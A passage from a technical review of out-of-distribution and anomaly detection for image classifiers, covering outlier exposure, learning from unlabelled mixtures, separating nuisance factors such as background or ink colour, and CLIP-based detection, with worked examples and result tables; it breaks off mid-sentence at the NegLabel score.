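Li and colleagues find that several common remedies don't solve the problem. Adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence helped some models detect textures, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they get the same confidence, so combining the scores can't separate them.

Other methods measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model parameters are right. One way is to train several classifiers and measure how much they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer parameter settings remain plausible, but unknown classes do not become rarer. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, more training data made such a detector worse.

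Larger networks and broader pretraining help. Across 54 models, those that classified ImageNet more accurately generally detected OOD images better. But even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. Some models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of this set's images, did unusually well on it, but they had already learned from labels for the supposedly new classes.

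These experiments show that labels cannot guarantee detection. Li and colleagues go further and call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which seems too harsh as a practical verdict, since they accept that such detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results. A classifier trained on a wildlife website's labels for thousands of species will probably learn features that also distinguish many unknown species, but the website's operators can't tell from the labels which ones.

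### Training on sample outliers

A more direct way to specify what is abnormal is to provide examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier on its usual labelled images and also on a large set of outliers, for which it should have no preference among the known classes. Training minimises

average of −log f_y(x) over normal images + λ × average of H(U; f(x′)) over outliers,

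where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, and λ is a weight, which they set to 0.5 for images. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities for all K classes and the classifier's actual output:

H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x′).

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs is shown an image of an aeroplane as an outlier during training. If it gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%, the penalty is 1.52. If it gives each 50%, the penalty falls to its minimum of 0.69. After training, low confidence should therefore be a better sign that an image is OOD.

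For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed any images that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. For the two larger datasets in the table, the outliers came from ImageNet-22K with the usual thousand classes removed. The table shows the average AUROC (%) of softmax confidence on OOD sets separate from the training outliers.

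| Normal images | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places | 66.5 | 90.6 |

Outlier exposure doesn't require class labels. Hendrycks and colleagues also applied it to a density model of CIFAR-10, adding a penalty whenever an outlier's −log p(x) failed to exceed a normal image's by a set margin. Because of the likelihood paradox, the model's AUROC on house numbers was only 15.8% before this training. It rose to 75.8% afterwards, and the average over eight OOD sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. The outliers provided some of the information that the model could not have learned from normal images alone, namely which other images should be assigned low likelihood.

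The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. Normal images with added noise did not work, because the classifier learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data and the outliers came from CIFAR-100, average precision was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with thirty, but going beyond fifty added almost nothing. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since 50,000 of the 80 million web photographs worked nearly as well as a larger sample.

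Outliers that closely resemble normal data can keep a network from relying on an easy but superficial difference. In text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection by making the format of the outliers more like that of the normal sentences. When they gave more weight to difficult image outliers, detection improved for the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse for simple ones such as noise.

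### How many outliers are enough?

A few outliers can be enough if they resemble the anomalies that matter. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, treated one class as normal and the other classes as abnormal, without using any labels within the normal data. They compared an ordinary classifier, trained to separate normal images from outliers, with a method called hypersphere classification. The latter maps each image to a vector φ(x) and uses its squared length as the OOD score. Its loss is

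‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image, and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier.

Training therefore keeps the vectors of normal images short and makes those of outliers longer. An outlier whose vector has a squared length of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, while one with a squared length of 3 has a loss of 0.05.

On 30 ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier with about 256 random outliers beat CSI, the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 91.6%. With the full set of outliers, the classifier reached 97.7%. Hypersphere classification did better with very few outliers, presumably because it also requires normal images to stay close together, but the ordinary classifier overtook it at around 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

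Liznerski and colleagues then looked for the best and worst single outlier for each normal class. With the best outliers, hypersphere classification had an average AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. Its CIFAR-10 average fell to 43.3%, below chance, with the worst outliers. The ordinary classifier's AUROC on ImageNet was 75.5% with the best outliers and 26.3% with the worst.

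This search would not work in real use because it chose outliers by their AUROC on the test anomalies, but it does show how much context one image can provide. For ships, the most useful outliers for hypersphere classification were brownish outdoor photographs, and the least useful often had colours similar to the normal class. An outlier that resembles a normal image in most respects could in principle be very informative, but a single one may teach the network to reject features that normal images also have.

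The held-out-class test, where the normal data are more varied, needed more outliers. Random photographs were of little use for finding defects. On MVTec AD, which contains images of intact and damaged products, hypersphere classification reached an AUROC of about 70% with all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, whereas a specialised method reached about 99%. Adding more outliers made little difference. A photograph of a cat differs from one of an intact screw in so many ways that a network can tell them apart without learning anything about damaged threads.

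Random web photographs would have a similar problem at the dog park. They differ from those in the folder in animal, ground and colour, and a network could use any of these to separate the two sets. A network that relied on the green of the grass would suit the groundskeeper but miss the cats that the gatekeeper wants to detect. As with the reference collections for likelihood ratios, the gatekeeper would do better with photographs of other animals on grass, and the groundskeeper with photographs of dogs on other surfaces.

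### Does exposure to some outliers help with others?

Li and colleagues object that outlier exposure solves the problem only for anomalies similar to the training outliers. The classifier still has no output for "none of these", and the features that distinguish one OOD set often fail on another. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from TIN-597, an ImageNet-based collection. Detection improved on most sets with new classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

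Li and colleagues also tried giving a classifier an extra class for OOD images. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. They consider an extra class the most natural way to correct the mismatch, but only if its examples represent the anomalies that the system will meet. They doubt that this is realistic for self-driving cars, where each surprise may be different.

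The best argument for sample outliers is that a varied set can improve detection of images unlike any in the set. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC for icons such as emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Two outlier classes, cups and skyscrapers, are a very narrow sample, and in the experiments with CIFAR-100, ten classes worked noticeably less well than thirty. Still, the failure on MNIST is a good reason not to assume that any particular collection is broad enough.

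Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising familiar objects. It trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of images, and some familiar objects may look unusual enough to fall into that range. In Li and colleagues' test, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A user who wants the system to recognise dogs in fog would get better outlier detection but worse recognition.

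Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible, which suggests that any loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how strongly and how long the outliers influence training, but this doesn't address the concern about fog. It is simpler to use separate networks for classification and detection, as Liznerski and colleagues' detectors allow. The classifier then keeps its accuracy, though the detector may still reject an image of a dog in fog if fog was common among the outliers and absent from the normal images.

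### Learning from unlabelled images in use

Collecting suitable outliers can be difficult, but a system in use receives new images all the time, and some of them may be OOD. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove that such a mixture can be enough to learn the best detector, even if nobody sorts it. They assume a clean sample from the normal distribution P₀ and an unlabelled sample from

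P_X = (1 − π)P₀ + πP₁,

where P₁ is the distribution of novelties and π is their share. If h₀, h₁ and h_X are the corresponding densities, dividing by h₀ gives

h_X(x)/h₀(x) = (1 − π) + π × h₁(x)/h₀(x).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, h₁/h₀ is the best score for detecting novelties. As long as π is above zero, h_X/h₀ ranks every image in the same order. A user can therefore detect novelties by training a classifier to tell the clean sample from the unlabelled one, without knowing π or having any labelled novelties.

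An example from Li and colleagues shows the advantage over density scores. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novelties follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 85.5%. If a tenth of the unlabelled values are novelties, the ratio h_X/h₀ is 1.64 at 2 and 0.90 at −2, so it correctly marks only 2 as suspicious. Its AUROC is 92.1%, the highest possible. If the novelties were centred on −2 instead, the ratio's ranking of these two values would reverse, but the density scores would stay the same.

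This avoids some of the impossibility results for detectors that never see OOD data. Blanchard and colleagues even allow novelties to overlap with normal images, because when there are many novelties, some kinds of image are more common in the mixture than in the clean sample. Fang and colleagues' learner could not detect such an excess.

The method works less well when novelties are rare, because its possible error grows in proportion to 1/π. If novelties make up 1% of the unlabelled images, a classifier that falls 0.1 percentage points short of the best separation between the two samples can miss up to 10 percentage points more novelties than necessary. If π is zero, both samples come from the same source, and the classifier can only guess. For this case, Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing in a few artificial points spread evenly over the possible inputs. Like a plain density score,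 this assumes that novelties are equally likely everywhere.

The mixture also cannot fully determine how many novelties it contains. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled photographs show cats and the rest look like the normal dogs. The novelties could come from a source that makes up 10% of the mixture and contains only cats, or from one that makes up 20% and is half cats and half ordinary dogs. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share of novelties that explains how the mixture differs from the normal data. They can estimate a lower limit for π, but they prove that no useful upper limit holds for all distributions, since some novelties may be too similar to normal images to detect in any finite sample.

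### A guarantee for neural networks

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, combine an unlabelled mixture with class labels for the clean images. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. For each unlabelled image, it treats the classifier's prediction as the correct label and computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which that image would change the network's weights. It then subtracts the average gradient of the labelled images from this gradient.

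The differences for familiar images should be small, while those for OOD images should be larger and tend to point in a common direction. SAL finds the direction v along which the differences are largest overall, and scores each unlabelled image by

τ = ((gradient − average gradient) · v)².

SAL treats images that score above a threshold as candidate outliers. The threshold can be set so that 95% of the labelled images score below it. SAL then trains a second classifier to separate the labelled images from the candidates, and uses this classifier as the detector.

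Du, Fang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the filter makes few errors and the final detector performs nearly as well as the best detector its type of network can represent. The proof requires a smooth loss function and a classifier that can achieve low error on the known classes. The mixture must also differ enough from the labelled images, and both samples must be large compared with the number of parameters in the network. This last condition is hard to meet because modern networks often have more parameters than training images. The guarantee explains why the method can work, but it probably doesn't provide a usable error limit for a particular network.

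The experiments used 25,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100 and a mixture of 90% normal images, also from CIFAR-100, and 10% OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, SAL missed an average of 1.9% of OOD images. WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from mixtures, missed 7.8%, and KNN+, a nearest-neighbour method that uses only normal images, missed 46.4%.

The comparison with KNN+ mostly measures the value of knowing the anomalies in advance. When the test used house numbers as OOD images, for instance, the mixture also contained house numbers. This setup is realistic if the same kinds of anomaly keep arriving, but it gives little evidence about detecting a new kind that first appears after training.

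The filter doesn't have to be very accurate. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and textures as the OOD images, it missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar images. At those rates, in a mixture of 900 familiar images and 100 outliers, it would select about 33 familiar images and 70 outliers, so nearly a third of its selections would be wrong. In the main experiments, the final detector still missed only 5.7% of textures.

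Both guarantees assume that the familiar images in the mixture come from the same distribution as the clean ones. Suppose the gatekeeper compares the folder of brown dogs on grass with 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a week in winter. Of these, 890 show brown dogs on grass, 100 show brown dogs on snow and 10 show brown cats on grass. A detector that learns to flag everything new that week will flag 110 photographs, and the 100 of dogs on snow will be false alarms for the gatekeeper. In summer, if cats were the only change, the same method would flag all the cats and nothing else.

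## Can relevant variation be separated from irrelevant variation?

The gatekeeper's false alarms in winter would stop if the detector stored the animal and the ground in separate parts of its features. The gatekeeper could then score only the animal, and the groundskeeper only the ground. Researchers call features disentangled when changing one factor behind an image, such as the ground, changes only one part of them. Many methods try to learn such features from unlabelled images, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do so without further assumptions about the data.

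### Rotating the factors

Suppose two independent numbers determine each photograph, a for the animal and b for the ground, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two new numbers:

u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2.

This rotates the plane of possible (a, b) pairs by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two independent standard normals, so u and v are also independent and standard normal. Since a and b can be recovered from u and v, for any process that turns (a, b) into photographs, there is another that turns (u, v) into the same photographs with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the photographs can't determine which pair is the real one. If it recovers u and v instead of a and b, changing only the animal changes both numbers.

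The full theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a density. The proof first replaces each factor's value with the fraction of its distribution below that value, which gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then converts these into normally distributed numbers, rotates them, and reverses the two conversions. For two uniform factors, this procedure with a 45-degree rotation leaves the point (0.50, 0.50) where it is and moves (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.76), so two points that differed only in the first factor now differ in both. Infinitely many rotations mix the factors in this way.

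The ambiguity matters for a detector when someone discards some of the features. The squared distance from the mean is the same in both descriptions, because a² + b² = u² + v². But if someone discards v, believing it records the ground, the remaining feature u responds equally strongly to the animal and to the ground.

Real photographs may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives. For example, methods can recover factors that are not normally distributed and that mix only linearly. The user still has to pick a method whose assumptions fit the data, and Locatello and colleagues found this difficult. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Adding the strength of each method's main penalty raised this to 59%, and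 the random starting point accounted for the rest. No score they could compute without labels reliably identified the good models.

The folder of brown dogs on grass has a more basic problem because neither the animal nor the ground varies. Separating the two requires other photographs and some information about what distinguishes them.

### Labelling what to ignore

One option is to label the nuisance factor. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red Panda*, argue that users can rarely list every kind of anomaly in advance but often know of some variation that should not count as one. In their example, all the taxi drivers in a set of traffic videos are women and all the bus drivers are men. A detector of traffic violations might then flag a woman driving a bus lawfully. The labels can also be easy to obtain. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, distinguished photographs of shoes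 from sketches of them with 99.97% accuracy.

Red PANDA starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and splits the normal images into groups by nuisance label, such as photographs and sketches. Ordinary contrastive training pushes the features of different images apart, which the network can easily do by encoding whether an image is a photograph or a sketch. Red PANDA pushes apart only images from the same group, so encoding that difference doesn't help. The features of each group spread over the same space with roughly the same distribution, and they no longer indicate which group an image came from.

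A network could also achieve this by discarding useful information, so a second network has to rebuild each image from its features and its nuisance label. The label supplies the nuisance information, so the features need to record only the rest of the image. The OOD score is the distance from a test image to the nearest training image in feature space.

Equal distributions don't guarantee that the features match in meaning. The network could give sketches of boots the same features as photographs of sandals, even if the overall feature distributions for sketches and photographs are equal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the features often match in meaning in practice.

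The tests include normal images that combine familiar attributes in a new way. In the shoe dataset, training includes sketches of sandals and photographs of boots, but photographs of sandals and sketches of boots appear only in the test. Slippers are the true anomalies. The other two datasets show cars and toys, with camera angle as the nuisance factor. In the table, "false alarms" is the AUROC for telling new combinations from familiar ones, so the ideal is 50%. The last column shows how well the detector ranks true anomalies above new combinations.

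| Dataset | Detector | True anomalies against all normal images | False alarms | True anomalies against new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet features | 94.6 | 56.4 | 91.6 |
| Cars | MSCL | 94.3 | 59.5 | 91.7 |
| Cars | Red PANDA | 98.5 | 50.6 | 98.0 |
| Toys | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet features | 90.8 | 81.9 | 76.8 |
| Toys | MSCL | 94.8 | 87.0 | 81.1 |
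| Toys | Red PANDA | 95.3 | 58.1 | 94.3 |
| Shoes | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet features | 50.0 | 63.1 | 45.5 |
| Shoes | MSCL | 48.6 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Shoes | Red PANDA | 78.1 | 71.1 | 71.9 |

The toy results show how much an ordinary test can miss. MSCL and Red PANDA differ by half a point in the first column, but MSCL gives a familiar toy at a new angle a higher score than a familiar combination 87% of the time. On the shoes, Red PANDA does far better than the other detectors but still raises many false alarms, probably because sketches and photographs differ so much.

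These datasets are tidy, and Cohen and colleagues expect the method to do worse on ordinary photographs and when the groups have very little in common. For example, if the park's grass photographs showed only terriers and its gravel photographs only hounds, forcing the two groups to have the same features would also remove much of the difference between the breeds.

### What stays the same across hospitals and continents

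Sometimes nobody can name the nuisance factor, but the images come from several places, cameras or seasons. Researchers call each source an environment and treat what changes between environments as a nuisance. The user supplies the context by choosing how to divide the images. The gatekeeper would choose environments that have the same animals on different ground, while the groundskeeper would choose environments that have the same ground with different animals.

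An early method, in *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2022), pairs each image with the most similar image from another environment and trains the network to give the two similar features. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) leaves a pretrained network unchanged and deletes some of its features. Its method, Stylist, computes the Wasserstein distance between each feature's distributions in every pair of environments. This distance measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a feature is always 0.2 on grass and 0.9 on gravel, the distance is 0.7. Stylist averages these distances for each feature and drops the features with the highest averages.

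Smeu and colleagues tested it on three datasets, using environments absent from training. The first contains satellite images of buildings, with Australia as the new environment. The second is DomainNet, with two kinds of drawing as the new styles. For the third, they pasted objects onto landscapes so that the normal objects nearly always appeared with certain kinds of scenery. The figures are AUROC percentages for a nearest-neighbour detector.

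| Features from | Dataset | All features | After dropping features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Satellite images | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| ResNet-18 | DomainNet | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Pasted objects | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| CLIP | Satellite images | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| CLIP | DomainNet | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| CLIP | Pasted objects | 94.5 | 94.9 |

Most of these gains are small, and the table reports results for whichever share of features worked best. Since one option is to keep all the features, the method can't score worse than that on this measure. The largest gain in the paper, eight points with another version of the detector, only raised the AUROC on satellite images from 42% to 50%, which is chance.

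The ranking seems sound. When Smeu and colleagues computed features for the object and the landscape separately and joined them, the 40% of features that Stylist ranked as most dependent on the environment all came from the landscape. Ordinary features may mix the two, as in the rotation example, so deleting a feature can remove information about the object along with the background. *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness* (2023) found that removing features improves detection at first but worsens it when too few remain.

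Stylist also assumes that the nuisance factor changes more between environments than the content does. If huskies visited the park mainly in winter, features that recognise huskies would look like features that recognise snow.

In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train the features instead of deleting some of them. They use a small example to show that the features must be both invariant and informative. Each object consists of three numbers. The first two are equal in every normal object, and the third records the environment. Features that keep only the first number ignore the environment but can't distinguish the normal object (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). Features that keep all three detect the anomaly but also react to a new environment. Features that keep only the first two detect the anomaly and ignore the environment.

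Existing detectors already encourage informative features, so Carvalho and colleagues add a penalty for features that vary with the environment:

penalty = sum over pairs of environments of MMD(features in one, features in the other),

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two distributions from samples of each. They added it to six detectors, including Red PANDA. One task was to find tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. The penalty raised AUROC at hospitals absent from training by 2% to 8%.

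Another task used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on water or land backgrounds. Waterbirds were normal and landbirds abnormal, but 3,498 of the normal training images had a land background and only 184 had water. On test images with water backgrounds, the penalty improved AUROC by 5% to 15%. The 184 images were apparently enough to show that the background could vary. Without any such images in the training set, the penalty could not have compared normal images across backgrounds.

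If the penalty's weight is too high, the network can satisfy it by giving every image the same features. The penalty also compares only normal images, so it doesn't ensure that anomalies look the same in every environment. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this is harmless as long as being abnormal doesn't itself change the image's style.

### Boats on water

Class labels can make a nuisance factor more harmful when the two are correlated in the training data. If most waterbirds appear on water, a classifier can use the water to recognise them, and may then confidently label a boat on water "waterbird". Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, using pictures of water and land without birds. The classifier labelled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird".

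They also varied the share of training birds that appeared on their usual background. The table shows the percentage of OOD images the energy score missed when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

| Birds on their usual background | Empty water and land scenes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 15.3 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 25.5 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 43.9 |

The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 12 points for the empty scenes, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The gap between the two columns is clearer, and it was even wider for the Mahalanobis distance, which missed 69% of the empty scenes at the middle setting but under 1% of OOD images with unfamiliar backgrounds.

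In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) use the term shared-nuisance OOD for inputs whose content is new but whose irrelevant features, such as background, match the training data. They point out that these inputs are common in real use. For example, a factory's camera photographs broken products in the same place as intact ones. Tests that take their OOD images from a different dataset rarely include such inputs, because those images usually have new backgrounds too.

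Their remedy starts by reweighting the training images so that the label and the nuisance factor become independent. If y is the label and z the nuisance factor, each image gets the weight

p(y) / p(y | z).

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 90 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 90 of them on land. Waterbirds make up half of all the birds but 90% of those on water, so a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. They make up only 10% of the birds on land, so a waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. In each class, the 90 common images and the 10 rare ones now have the same total weight, 50, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird. This should improve confidence scores, because the classifier is less likely to rely on the background.

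Distance scores need a further step, because the features may still encode the background. Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty on I(z; r(x), y), the information that the features r(x) and the label y together give about the nuisance z. Penalizing only the information in the features would not be enough. For example, suppose a feature equals 1 for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and 0 otherwise. In the reweighted data, this feature alone gives no information about the background, but combined with the bird label it determines the background exactly.

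The reweighting has to come before the penalty because, in the original data, knowing the bird gives about half a bit of information about the background. Without reweighting, penalising all such information would also penalise recognising birds.

When backgrounds are unlabelled, Zhang and Ranganath suggest using the border of each image as a stand-in, provided the object is in the middle. They adapt their training method from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which used the parts of chest X-rays outside the lungs in a similar way when predicting pneumonia. Zhang and Ranganath report substantially better detection of shared-nuisance inputs, even where general methods for coping with new environments had not helped.

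Reweighting can only use combinations that exist in the data, so if every waterbird were on water, no weight could produce one on land. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces a method that is meant for unidentified correlations and needs no labels for the nuisance factor. Locatello and colleagues' argument implies that such a method must get its information from some other assumption.

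### Red cones and blue cones

Labels from a related task can also indicate which variation matters. Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, start with a network that has learned to classify ImageNet and train it further to separate normal images from sample outliers. Further training can erase what the network learned from ImageNet, so their method, ADIB, adds a penalty that grows as the weights θ move away from their original values θ₀:

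loss = outlier-exposure loss + α‖θ − θ₀‖.

A second version, ADRA, freezes the original weights and learns only small linear corrections to each layer.

Deecke and colleagues tested which differences the detectors could detect by changing one factor at a time in photographs of a robot arm holding an object. The normal object was a small red cone. The outliers had other colours, shapes and sizes, but never included the anomalies used in the test. All four detectors started from the same ImageNet weights. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

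| Change to the red cone | No outliers | Outliers only | ADRA | ADIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue instead of red | 11.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cube instead of cone | 12.3 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 98.6 |
| Large instead of small | 9.9 | 17.7 | 43.8 | 88.1 |

Outliers were enough to detect the new colour, but detecting the new shape and size also required the network to preserve its ImageNet features. The scores near 10% are far below chance, so these detectors did react to the changes, but they rated the altered objects as more normal than the red cone.

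In another test, colour was the nuisance factor. The detectors had to distinguish cubes from cones of any colour after seeing normal cones in only one or a few colours. The transfer-based method was again more robust than outlier exposure alone, especially when the normal data included few colours. It flagged a change of colour in the earlier test but largely tolerated it in this one. The choice of normal images and outliers can explain the difference, since the outliers in this test had different shapes but no additional colours.

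ADIB also did well on Ahmed and Courville's held-out-class test, with an average precision of 74.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.6% for their best method. Much of this gain came from the outliers, which Deecke and colleagues took from CIFAR-100. A network trained with these outliers from random weights reached 60.3%. Starting from ImageNet weights raised this to 64.9%, and penalizing changes to those weights raised it to 74.6%. ImageNet also includes cats, dogs and frogs, so the pretrained network had already learned from labels for some of the classes that were supposed to be new.

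### Red ink and black ink

A trained classifier can have blind spots that nobody intended. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tests 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks and finds that most detect an unfamiliar artefact more easily if its colour resembles that of the region the classifier relies on. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

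The main tests used a classifier that distinguishes malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Its training photographs contained no ink marks or colour charts, so images with these artefacts counted as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which is close in colour to the lesions, than for black ink. Black ink looks less like the training photographs, so one would expect it to be easier to detect. Across the real skin images, AUROC was lower for artefacts of a dissimilar colour than for those of a similar colour, by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use the network's internal features and 1.5 points for methods based on its confidence.

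Red and black artefacts might differ in other ways, such as size or position, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally, and the pattern remained. An experiment with chest X-rays gives more direct evidence that the pattern comes from what the classifier has learned. The classifier was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting bright squares added to the images than dark ones. When the classifier was trained on copies with darkened hearts, the distance was better at detecting dark squares.

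The effect also appeared for ink on metal nuts and pills, although those tests had only 16 and 18 OOD images. The study left out large pretrained networks such as CLIP because their training data might have included the test images, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

According to the study, changing an artefact's colour shifts the image's features mostly along directions in which normal images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight, so even a large change of colour can have almost no effect on the score.

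Randomly changing colours during training was not a reliable cure. It narrowed the gap for some methods and widened it for others, and the stronger version cost the classifier 5.5 points of accuracy. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features worked more consistently. The study first measured how well each principal component separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours, then collected the best five in a matrix U. Each feature vector F becomes

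F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F,

which subtracts the part of F that lies along those five directions. The study found the directions using colour charts and tested them on ink, where the projection reduced the gap between colours for several feature-based methods. It did not remove the effect entirely, and finding the directions required examples of artefacts sorted by colour.

Artefacts that are hard to detect can still cause classification errors. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, so a clinic would want an alarm for both.

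### The price of ignoring a factor

A detector that ignores a factor can't flag images that are unusual only in that factor. In the skin classifier, projecting out colour-sensitive directions helps make ink detection less dependent on ink colour, but it could also hide a new type of lesion that differs from known ones mainly in colour. The skin benchmarks can't measure this loss, because their OOD images differ only in ink and colour charts. Similarly, Red PANDA ignores camera angle, which is useful for recognising new car models, but a traffic monitor with the same features might miss a car facing the wrong way.

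Removing a nuisance factor can also weaken the signal the user wants. Suppose every feature has a variance of 1, and a cat shifts the features by 3 in a direction 30 degrees from the one that represents the ground. Removing the ground direction leaves a shift of 3 × sin 30° = 1.5, so the cat's contribution to the squared distance falls from 9 to 2.25. The detector could then mistake a cat for a slightly unusual dog. If the two directions were perpendicular, removing the ground direction would not weaken the cat's signal.

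A safer approach is to keep both parts of the features and give each its own score. Suppose a user has managed to separate the animal from the ground, and the four photographs have these squared distances:

| Photograph | Animal score | Ground score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog on grass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Brown cat on grass | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Brown dog on snow | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Brown cat on snow | 16 | 25 | 41 |

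No threshold on the sum can flag the cat on grass and accept the dog on snow. With separate scores, the gatekeeper can set a threshold of 10 on the animal score and the groundskeeper a threshold of 10 on the ground score, and each gets the alarms they want. A manager who had to respond to both alarms would see more false alarms than either of them. If each threshold accepts 95% of normal photographs and the scores are independent, about 10% of normal photographs will set off at least one alarm.

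## Can a written description tell the detector what counts as abnormal?

To score the animal and the ground separately, someone has to find the features that record each one. With an image-text model, the user can name the animal and the ground instead. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two on 400 million captioned pictures so that an image and its caption get similar feature vectors. The cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a phrase's vector, called their cosine similarity, measures how well the phrase fits the image. It is typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one.

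Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). The user lists the known classes, and CLIP encodes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each. If sᵢ is the similarity between image x and the sentence for class i, the score is

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

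where T is a constant called the temperature, and a low score marks the image as OOD. This is softmax confidence with similarities in place of a classifier's raw scores. It works because an unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to all the names, whereas a familiar one fits one name better than the rest. On ImageNet, at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, MCM missed 43% of OOD images. Using the highest similarity without the softmax missed 69%.

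MCM needs only class names, not training images. Its average AUROC on four OOD sets was 90.8%, compared with 82.0% for softmax confidence from a classifier that Ming and colleagues trained on CLIP's image features with ImageNet's labels. The energy score from the same kind of classifier was slightly higher than MCM's, at 92.3%. All four sets are of the older kind, in which many supposedly unfamiliar images show ImageNet objects.

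The class names helped with the problem of boats on water. In a test based on Waterbirds, where the OOD images had familiar backgrounds but no birds, MCM missed 5.9% of them and the trained classifier's softmax confidence missed 39.6%. However, the Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features missed only 2.2% without using any text at test time, so the class names don't account for all of the improvement.

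MCM can't distinguish normal from abnormal images at the dog park, because the gatekeeper has only one known class, "dog", and a softmax over a single name gives every image a score of 1.

### Names of absent classes

The gatekeeper can fix this by also naming things that should not appear. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, call such names negative labels. Their score, NegLabel, is

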